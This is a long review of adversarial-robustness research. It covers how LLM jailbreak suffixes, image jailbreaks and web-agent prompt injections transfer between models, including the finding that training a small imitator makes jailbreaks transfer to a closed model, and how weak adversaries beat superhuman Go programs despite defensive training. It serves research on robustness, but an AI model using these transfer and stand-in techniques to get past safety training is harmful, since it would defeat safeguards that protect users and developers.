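Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found that strings like Zou's, which they call triggers, are much less universal than people had believed. They used the same source models and tried the triggers on 13 open chat models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Transfer was inconsistent, and the triggers hardly raised the share of harmful answers on six of the models. Two other attack methods gave similar results.

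The six resistant models were versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling. Their developers had used preference optimisation for safety, meaning methods such as RLHF that train a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Most of the vulnerable models had received only supervised fine-tuning. They could look safe because they refused plain harmful requests, but triggers for them were easy to find.

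Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the original experiment, with the same search length and the same way of judging success, and got similar results on the models that Zou's team had tested. The attacks still didn't transfer to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They conclude that the two studies' results differ mainly because theirs covers a wider range of models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, though OpenAI could have changed its models or added filters since 2023.

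Triggers found on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the other. But the triggers often failed even on the model they were developed on, which weakens this result as evidence against transfer. After searches of up to 24 hours, triggers developed on the larger model raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average.

Preference optimisation may not fully explain the resistance. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with preference optimisation on the same dataset, and both versions were easy to attack. They suspect that the model was too small, or had too little data, for preference optimisation to work properly. If so, size helps by making safety training more effective.

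Results also vary within a single model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the harmful request and the particular suffix as well as the target model, so a success rate based on a few suffixes can be misleading.

### Image jailbreaks

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so attackers can also target them with images. Image jailbreaks seemed likely to transfer between these models, because adversarial images transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks had transferred between chatbots.

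Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. They could always find an image that jailbroke the model they were attacking, but it had little or no effect on other models, even those that used the same language model or image-processing network. An image developed against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

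The team got partial transfer only between near-copies. When models started from identical components and differed slightly in training data, the image raised the harmfulness score of the other models' answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model under attack. Transfer also faded as a model received more training. But attacking eight close relatives of a target together produced strong transfer in most cases. Schaeffer and colleagues say they made serious efforts to find transferable image jailbreaks and mostly failed, but stress that they aren't claiming none exist.

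Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Two networks may respond identically to every input while representing it differently inside. A change to the input will then affect both equally, but a change made directly to one network's internal representation may not have the same effect when applied to the other.

In a simple case, one network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and outputs w·φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network stores the same numbers in rotated form, as Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the weights Qᵀw. The rotations cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every x, and any attack that changes x works equally well on both. If the attacker instead adds the same δ to each network's internal numbers, the first output changes by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). For a random rotation, the second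 change is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one. If the attacker chose δ to do the most damage to the first network, the effect on the second is on average only about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the effect on the first, or about 1.2% when H is 4,096.

The vision-language models tested use a component called an adapter to convert each image into a form that the language model can use. Adapters differ greatly between models, so an image behaves more like a change to a model's internal numbers than like ordinary text. To check this, Gupta and colleagues developed text jailbreaks on pairs of models from the collection that Schaeffer's team had mainly used, then tried them on the other 14 models. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, whereas image jailbreaks had barely worked on any of those models.

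This makes capability an unlikely explanation for why the image attacks failed. The same models were often vulnerable to transferred text attacks, and their resistance to image attacks was an unintended result of how their developers had connected their components. Models trained on images and text together from the start might behave differently, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test any.

### Similarity between models

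In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what makes a jailbreak likely to transfer from one model to another. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. To measure how alike two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and checked how far the models agreed on which prompts were similar.

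The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never weak for very similar pairs, but it varied for less similar ones. The relationship between similarity and prediction was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. The measure also shows how predictable success is, not how common. A model on which only ten prompts worked could still score highly if those were the ten that worked best on the source model.

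Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more alike by training a source model to imitate a target's answers to harmless requests. They mixed in the source model's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. This raised the similarity between Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jailbreaks then transferred better in this pair and in the two others they tried. This supports Zou's suspicion about Vicuna and GPT-3.5. It is also worrying for companies, because an attacker could build a good stand-in for a closed model without sending it any harmful requests.

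In two of the three pairs, the imitator had about half as many parameters as the target, so a stand-in doesn't have to match the target's size, at least over that range. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports a similar result for an attack that learns which of a set of known jailbreaks works best. After learning on Gemma 3 12B, the attack had a success rate of 87% against the 27-billion-parameter version, only two percentage points lower than when it learned on the larger model.

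### Attack costs and model size

Transfer matters most when a direct attack would take a lot of compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the compute needed to jailbreak three sizes of Qwen2.5 on half of 200 harmful requests. It compares GCG with a low-compute attack that picks at random from eight ready-made ways of disguising a request. In the table, compute is in trillions of calculations per request, and success is the share of requests for which the jailbreak worked within ten steps.

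| Model size | GCG: compute for 50% success | GCG: success | Disguises: compute for 50% success | Disguises: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. Much of that increase probably comes from running a model with 14 times as many parameters. The compute needed for the disguises rose less than threefold, and they still nearly always worked. They are also a form of transfer, because they came from the 2023 "Jailbroken" study of GPT-4 and Claude and nobody had to develop them again for Qwen.

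An attacker may be able to avoid most of the extra compute that GCG needs against a larger model by searching on a smaller one and reusing the results. Searching on the smallest model takes a twentieth of the compute of searching on the largest. If trying the results on the largest model takes almost no compute, this indirect attack needs less compute per success as long as more than one result in 20 transfers. In a separate test, Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG attacks on another open model, and these worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. A similar rate here would cut the compute per success to about a third of what a direct attack on the largest model needs, even though 15% is low compared with the figures in the table.

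### From strong models to weak ones

Attacks often transfer better from a robust model to a weak one than the other way round. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections on agents that use websites. On average, the other models were also hijacked on 82.5% of the tasks where an injection hijacked GPT-5. For DeepSeek-R1, which was easier to hijack, the average was 39.1%.

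Part of this difference arises because each transfer rate is a share of a different number of successful attacks. Suppose injections hijack a robust model on 10 tasks and a weak model on 40, including the same 10. The transfer rate is then 100% from the robust model to the weak one and 25% in the other direction, although the same 10 tasks overlap in both cases. Still, the figures suggest that most attacks that beat GPT-5 also beat weaker models, so an attacker who can break the strongest model can probably break the rest.

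*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an analysis of a public attack competition, found the same imbalance. It also found that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tend to share weaknesses.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 13 leading models and identifies attack strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and across several model families. Participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model to another, which may make transfer look more common than it is. The team also published 95 attacks that worked on an open Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Many attacks on open models clearly don't carry over, but we can't estimate the share from this collection because it includes only attacks that failed to transfer.

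Some attacks still work on models released later. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) took prompt injections from an earlier competition and replayed them unchanged on models that hadn't taken part. They succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22% against GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high. On existing agent benchmarks, attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time.

### Capability and resistance to transferred attacks

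Size is a poor guide to whether a transferred attack will work. Meade found that triggers developed on Vicuna alone hardly affected the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. But in tests by Zou and colleagues, a string developed on Vicuna alone worked on 34% of requests to GPT-3.5, a far more capable model. They also found that attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna nearly always worked on larger versions. The target's training and its similarity to the source model seem to matter more than its size.

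Nobody has yet measured how well attacks transfer across a wide range of model sizes while keeping everything else the same, and Gupta and colleagues list the effect of scale as a question for future work. They also suggest that scale might help attackers. Some researchers think that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. If so, attacks could transfer more easily between large models, including attacks on internal representations that now work only on closely related models.

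The 2023 results are enough to reject the claim that capability alone makes a model hard to fool. An automated search on the small models Vicuna and Guanaco found text that got GPT-4, a much more capable model, to comply with almost half of the harmful requests. The attacks that failed to transfer don't support the claim either, because some of the most resistant targets were small models with thorough safety training.

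## How could weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs?

Language models have to handle almost any text, so their developers can't train them on every kind of attack. The board game Go is much narrower, because an opponent can only make legal moves. The best Go programs have also been stronger than any person for years, so the game is a good test of whether skill alone can make a system hard to fool.

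Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and takes it off the board. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins, after White gets a few extra points to make up for moving second.

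### How KataGo chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, uses a similar approach. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win.

KataGo can play well by taking a move straight from the network, but it normally searches ahead first. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding roughly one position per visit. To decide where to add the next one, it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

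V + α·P·√N/(1 + n)

- V is the average estimated result of the positions already searched after that move, from the point of view of the player making it.
- P is the probability that the network gives the move.
- N is the number of visits so far to all the moves from this position, and n is the number to this one.
- α is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

A move gets more visits if it has looked good so far (V), or if the network rates it highly (P) and the search has hardly tried it. Search can correct a wrong initial rating, but V and P both come mainly from the network. If the network is badly wrong about a whole line of play, the search may spend thousands of visits on other moves.

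KataGo learned through self-play, playing about 57 million games against itself. Its network learned to predict which moves its search would choose and who would win. A better network made the search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network better moves to learn from.

### Why Go looked like a hard target

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo because it was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They estimated that it played like a top-100 European player without search and surpassed the best human players at about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put its rating at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top-ranked human. Under the usual rating formula, KataGo would be expected to win about 98% of games against that player.

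Self-play also looks much like adversarial training, because each copy of the program learns to exploit the other's mistakes. In an idealised form, it provably leads to a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play can fall short of this, for example by going in loops. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who keeps learning to beat the latest strategy may go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. But Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that such loops become less common in games like Go as players get stronger. If so, a program that beats the best human players should rarely lose to a beginner.

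### Training an opponent against one program

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced adversarial policies in 2020 and used them to beat simulated robots that were less skilled than people. Wang and colleagues later combined the idea with KataGo's training method.

Researchers froze KataGo so that it couldn't learn during the attack, then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against KataGo. The adversary's network started from random values and was small, needing about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needed to assess a position. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo.

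The adversary also searches ahead. When it simulates KataGo's turns, it takes the moves from KataGo's network instead of its own. It can therefore find plans that work against KataGo but would fail against a sensible opponent. The adversary needs to run KataGo's network but not to see its parameters, and anyone can run the network because the program is public.

An untrained adversary would lose almost every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little. The team therefore first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win. They then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

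The team was looking for a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and ordinary human players beat the adversary. They wanted the adversary to be weak because a program that simply played better Go than KataGo wouldn't reveal a blind spot in it.

### The pass attack

The first adversary used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. The adversary claims one corner, lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board, and leaves some weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes too early. The adversary then passes too, ending the game.

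Under the computer rules in these games, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The adversary's weak stones therefore keep most of KataGo's territory from counting, and the adversary wins with the points from its corner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, one move before it lost by about 86.

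Many Go players objected that this was a technicality. Two human players would agree that the weak stones were doomed and remove them before counting, so KataGo would win. In *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, an online discussion of the first version of the research, one of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and that its network receives the rules as part of its input. The team had also switched off KataGo's options for human-style play. One of the critics then checked the definitions and accepted that KataGo had made a real mistake.

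A more serious problem is that even a little search stops the pass attack. The workshop paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) reported a success rate above 80% against KataGo using enough search to be nearly superhuman. According to a participant in the online discussion, Wu could not get KataGo to make the losing pass when it used any search. The researchers later repeated their tests with settings closer to real matches. The adversary then won only 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits, or 88% if the adversary also simulated KataGo's search. It could not beat KataGo with 32 visits or more.

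The pass attack is therefore a genuine exploit of KataGo's network, but it doesn't work at the 128 visits that make KataGo superhuman.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers next added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The first adversary lost every game against the patched program, so they trained a new one against it.

The new adversary makes a small group of stones inside KataGo's area, where the group looks almost certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

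A strong player on the team analysed one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, and a good human player would also have had a large advantage from there. The adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring at any point before move 189 with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

This adversary beat KataGo without the patch, so the patch can't be the cause of KataGo's losses. The table shows how often the adversary won without the patch. It always used 600 visits per move.

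| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The test at 10 million visits had only 50 games, so the opponent's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even at 58%, KataGo would lose more often than it wins. A search that large takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, so few people would use it.

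More search helped KataGo, but the adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. In a sample of games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the last chance to save the ring came about six moves before the capture. When KataGo had 10 million visits, and the adversary had trained against stronger search, the last chance came about eight moves before. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and let it search each one again with 1 billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

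Training the adversary used 14% as much compute as training KataGo, though an earlier version that used 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. That is a lot of compute for an attacker, since KataGo's training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one powerful graphics processor. The adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo. It used so much compute mainly because every game required running KataGo, with a very large search in the later stages of training.

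None of this training made the adversary good at Go. *Human games*, a collection of game records from the project, shows Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beating it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ended up with a novice's ranking. The team had been looking for this loop, in which the adversary beats a superhuman program that can beat any novice, but a novice can beat the adversary.

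### Other programs and human attackers

The researchers then tried the same adversary on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). These counts are small, and both rates are far below the 97.3% against KataGo. But Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, point out that the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of games against these programs.

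The test also put the adversary at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, and those predictions were wrong whenever Leela Zero or ELF played differently. The low win rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an adversary trained against either program would do. Wu gave both programs test positions with rings, and they misjudged these badly too.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) used a similar method to beat a different program, a private copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero, in 65% of games. AlphaZero was using 800 visits, and Wang and colleagues estimate that its strength at that setting was somewhere between a strong professional and slightly superhuman.

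People can carry out the cyclic attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a member of Wang's team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur rank, so he is a very strong player but not a professional. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero without computer help during the games, when each program used 100,000 visits per move.

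He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several programs, including ELF and the Chinese program Fine Art.

Finding the weakness took a large amount of compute, but anyone who plays well enough can now exploit it without repeating the search. Pelrine's success also shows that the attack is a general plan that a person can understand and adapt to a new opponent. It doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on very precise calculation.

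### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu gave his explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to cross the board.

A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. At each stone, the network adds that stone's own liberties to the total from its neighbour on one side and passes the result to its neighbour on the other. This works for a line of stones, or a line with branches, because the totals stop at the ends.

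A ring has no ends, so the count can continue around it and include the same liberties again. If a ring has eight liberties, for example, the count could reach 16 after a second lap and 24 after a third. A group that is about to run out of liberties would then look almost impossible to capture.

To avoid the mistake, the network would need to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and self-play rarely requires it. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. KataGo gets plenty of practice at ordinary capturing races, in which each player tries to fill the liberties of the other's group first, but Wu thinks too little of what it learns from them carries over to rings.

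Self-play also makes the blind spot hard to discover. Both players are copies of the same program, so when one misjudges a ring, the other usually does too. Training therefore gives neither copy an incentive to build rings on purpose or to attack them. The adversary could find the weakness because it was rewarded only for beating KataGo and started with none of KataGo's learned patterns of play.

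There is good evidence that rings cause the problem. Wu found that editing a position to break the ring removes KataGo's misjudgment, even when the rest of the tactical situation stays the same. Wang and colleagues compared positions with and without a complete ring, some differing by only one stone, and found a clear difference in a few parts of one late layer of the network. After Wu began using positions with rings to start a small fraction of KataGo's self-play games, its judgment of many such positions improved dramatically within two months, although a retrained adversary could still beat KataGo.

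The evidence for repeated counting is weaker, because none of these tests shows the network doing it. According to the essay, the explanation can't be complete, because KataGo correctly solves other problems about surrounded groups. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo fails only when there is a large ring. He said he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation that convolutional networks combined with too little data cause the problem.

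If Wu is right, the counting method resembles the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. It almost always works in ordinary games, but an opponent who knows when it fails can make it fail in nearly every game.

Some researchers found the result unsurprising, and one critic quoted in the online discussion said that the failure of simple self-play to produce unexploitable players was textbook material. The team answered that most machine-learning experts they had spoken to beforehand expected the attack to fail. The theory never guaranteed that KataGo would be safe, but many people had taken its record against strong players as a sign that it was.

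### Was KataGo ever superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses the attack to question whether programs like KataGo deserve to be called superhuman. In the comments, its author argues that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the source of the knowledge doesn't affect the result. Someone who beats a chess champion with an opening found by a computer has still beaten the champion. By the same reasoning, Pelrine's win over KataGo counts, so KataGo isn't better than every person.

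This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes the original prediction useless. If "superhuman" means that no person can beat a program by any method, any successful attack by a person would show only that the program wasn't superhuman and couldn't count against the prediction.

The prediction is testable only if "superhuman" describes skill alone. A program should count as superhuman if it reliably beats the best people when they play normally and haven't studied its particular weaknesses. Wu makes a similar distinction in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Gleave told the magazine that his team had started saying "typically superhuman".

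The evidence that KataGo meets this standard is strong but partly indirect. An early version of ELF won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating from that result through a chain of matches between programs. The calculation assumes that a program's results against one opponent predict its results against others, and the cyclic attack is a clear exception. But large rings hardly ever occur in normal games, so the weakness should have little effect on KataGo's results against professionals who don't know about it.

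Pelrine's own games are further evidence that he didn't win through ordinary skill. In one, he gave the program nine free stones at the start and still won. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. To win that game by playing better Go in general, Pelrine would have had to be far stronger than the world champion.

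On this definition, the result refutes the expectation that superhuman skill in a narrow domain is enough to make a system robust. KataGo is far better than people at ordinary Go, yet it regularly loses to a program that novices can beat. Separately built programs have the same weakness, so a quirk of KataGo's training can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest testing similar attacks on strong systems in other games.

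## Did defensive training fix the Go programs?

Nobody had trained KataGo to resist attackers when Wang and colleagues beat it by surrounding and capturing a ring of its stones, so a modest effort at defence might have been enough to fix this. The weakness is simple enough to explain to a novice. A program also shouldn't have to give up skill to become robust, because a perfect player would cope with both ordinary and strange opponents.

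Tseng, McLean and colleagues, who included several of the people behind the original attack, tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Two were forms of adversarial training, and the third replaced KataGo's type of neural network. Both forms of adversarial training stopped the original attack, but all three defended programs lost regularly to adversaries trained against them.

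### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness for a Go program in three ways.

A Go program is not human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, taking over some of its moves, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. An observer who knows how the game will go chooses which moves to hand over, because the person would otherwise have to predict the program's mistakes. The person plays those moves without the observer's knowledge of the game.

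Training-compute robustness is the least compute that anyone would need to train a successful adversary:

R(p) = min C(A), over all adversaries A that win at least a share 1 − p of their games

C(A) is the compute needed to train A, which is not allowed to use more compute per move than the program it attacks. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack only sets an upper limit on R(p). There is also a trivial limit at p = 0.5, where an attacker never needs more compute than the program's own training took, because an identical copy would win half the games.

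Inference-compute robustness is how quickly extra search improves the program's results against an adversary. For comparison, the team also measured this for each program against a copy of itself that always used 512 visits. A program that needs more search to beat a weak adversary than to beat this copy is not correcting its mistakes efficiently.

### KataGo's training on rings

In December 2022 Wu, KataGo's developer, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Go players online found other kinds of ring, and adding these raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but new adversaries kept beating KataGo. The table gives each adversary's compute, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the KataGo network it attacked.

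| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (no defence) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
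| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The 10% in the first row is lower than the 14% Wang and colleagues had estimated for the same adversary. The December 2023 network needs only about 64 visits to be superhuman, so it was playing at superhuman strength in all its losses in the table.

The defence had some effect. The cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied the shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training removed many, but not all, of the ways the attack could succeed.

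In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks that had beaten the December network. The team then trained the May 2023 adversary further, until it could beat the May 2024 network by building a larger, oblong ring. The total compute figures imply that this extra training took about 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of what KataGo's training had used by then. An attacker who already has a working adversary may therefore need little compute to get around a patch.

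People could also use the new attacks, though with more difficulty. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had copied the original attack, tried them on the December 2023 network, according to *Positional adversarial training*, a collection of annotated games from the project. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the cyclic attack on that network, with KataGo using 512 visits. He found the larger ring easier and won on his third attempt, with KataGo using 4,096 visits.

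### The gift attack

To find a non-cyclic attack, Tseng and colleagues started with a version of the original adversary from early in its training, before it had learned the cyclic attack. They trained it against the December 2023 network, and it learned an attack that exploits one of Go's less familiar rules.

A group of stones is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Go's superko rule prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position.

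In the gift attack, KataGo has nearly captured one of the adversary's groups and has a single stone inside it. KataGo then needlessly adds a second stone beside the first, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but that would restore the board position from before it added the second stone, so the superko rule forbids the move. This gives the adversary time to make a second eye, which makes its group safe.

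*Positional adversarial training* follows one game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206 onwards, KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones, at first without much harm. Giving away stones in the same way at move 344 saved one of the adversary's groups, and doing it again at move 366 saved a second group and decided the game.

Wu attributes the mistake to a blind spot in the network only two or three moves deep. The type of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the shape in which KataGo gives away the stones also appears in normal games, where it is usually harmless. When Wu changed the superko rule in positions from the attack, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though its input includes the rules and marks the moves that superko forbids. His best guess is that the network has learned that the shape is safe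 and encountered too few exceptions in training to learn when it isn't.

A short blind spot is easier for search to correct, which fits the results. The gift attack becomes much less effective when KataGo uses a lot of search. Pelrine got it to work only when KataGo used a single visit, and his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

Training on rings doesn't seem to have caused the weakness behind this attack, because Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions. This suggests that KataGo had at least two separate weaknesses all along, and researchers found the second only after training had made the first harder to exploit.

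### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training used a small number of attacks, and most of its games still started normally. Tseng and colleagues tried more aggressive defensive training on the undefended network from June 2022. They trained the network against an adversary until the network's win rate stopped improving, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and repeated the cycle nine times. During the defensive half of each cycle, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

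At 256 visits, each new network soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. It could also beat all the earlier adversaries, so training on a new adversary didn't undo the defenses learned against previous ones. But the networks rarely won every game, even against opponents that play Go very badly.

The ninth adversary still beat the ninth network in 59% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and in 42% when it used 65,536. Training this adversary took 26% as much compute as training the network. An outside attacker would not have had the eight earlier adversaries to build on, so the team also trained two adversaries without them.

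One of these, called the atari adversary, started from the same early version as the gift adversary. In Go, a stone or group is in atari when the opponent can capture it on the next move, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari. With less than 5% of the ninth network's training compute, it won 81% of games when the network used 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and its training had stopped making progress. The other new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and also failed when the network searched more. The original adversary had improved quickly against the undefended KataGo at higher visits, so the defence did help here.

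All these attacks used rings, which varied in size, position and the shape of the adversary's group inside them. A person would find the variations about equally easy to deal with, but the network had to learn them almost one at a time.

Wu thinks this is because there are so many kinds of ring. Rings can be large or small, the group inside can be safe or in danger, the ring may have an eye, and each surrounding group has its own number of liberties. Ten yes-or-no features like these would give 1,024 combinations. In Wu's view, an adversary learns one or two combinations that work and isn't rewarded for finding the rest, so training against it fixes only a small part of the problem.

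The network also lost some ordinary skill over the nine rounds. When both used 4,096 visits, the undefended network won 66% of its games against the network from the ninth round, a gap of about 115 Elo points. This is small compared with KataGo's lead over the best humans. The result doesn't prove that Go forces a trade-off between skill and robustness, because Tseng and colleagues deliberately accepted some loss of skill when they trained the network on so many games against adversaries.

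### A different kind of network

Wu had suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because convolutional networks pass information only between neighbouring points. A vision transformer, an image-processing relative of the networks behind language models, can combine information from anywhere on the board in each layer. If Wu is right, a transformer should judge rings better.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play. *Vision transformer*, another page of games from the project, estimates that the model played about as well as the strongest professionals at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The loss followed a complicated opening that has troubled other Go programs, and the opponent agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch.

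The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After more training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Pelrine beat the transformer the same way at the same number of visits.

The adversary's total training took 467% as much compute as the transformer's, mostly because it had already trained against KataGo. An attacker could have repeated the transformer's training with less compute and won half the games, so the result is little evidence about training-compute robustness. The transformer still clearly failed on human robustness, because it fell into a trap that an amateur could easily have avoided.

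The experiment shows that convolutional networks aren't the only ones that have trouble with rings. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the shared weakness comes either from KataGo's style of training, which combines self-play with search, or from deep learning more generally. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. Theirs was trained with about a fortieth of the compute used for the undefended KataGo, so it may also have had less chance to learn about rings.

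Part of Wu's original explanation has not been ruled out, because he blamed a lack of data as well as convolution. Self-play rarely produces rings, which could explain this lack.

But self-play doesn't seem to be necessary for the weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players instead of on self-play. One was purely convolutional, and the other, their ResTNet, alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. Both then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The attack worked 70% of the time on the convolutional network. Large rings are probably rare in human games too, so this result fits the view that the networks are trained on too few of them.

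The attack worked only 24% of the time on the hybrid. The hybrid also did better in ordinary play, winning 61% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54% for the convolutional network. Combining the two kinds of layer therefore seems to help a network evaluate rings. However, Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary against the hybrid, and the purely transformer-based program had also looked fairly safe until Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary against it.

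### What the defences achieved

None of the defended programs is human-robust. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time. The program only has to capture the group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring or, in the gift attack, keep its two stones.

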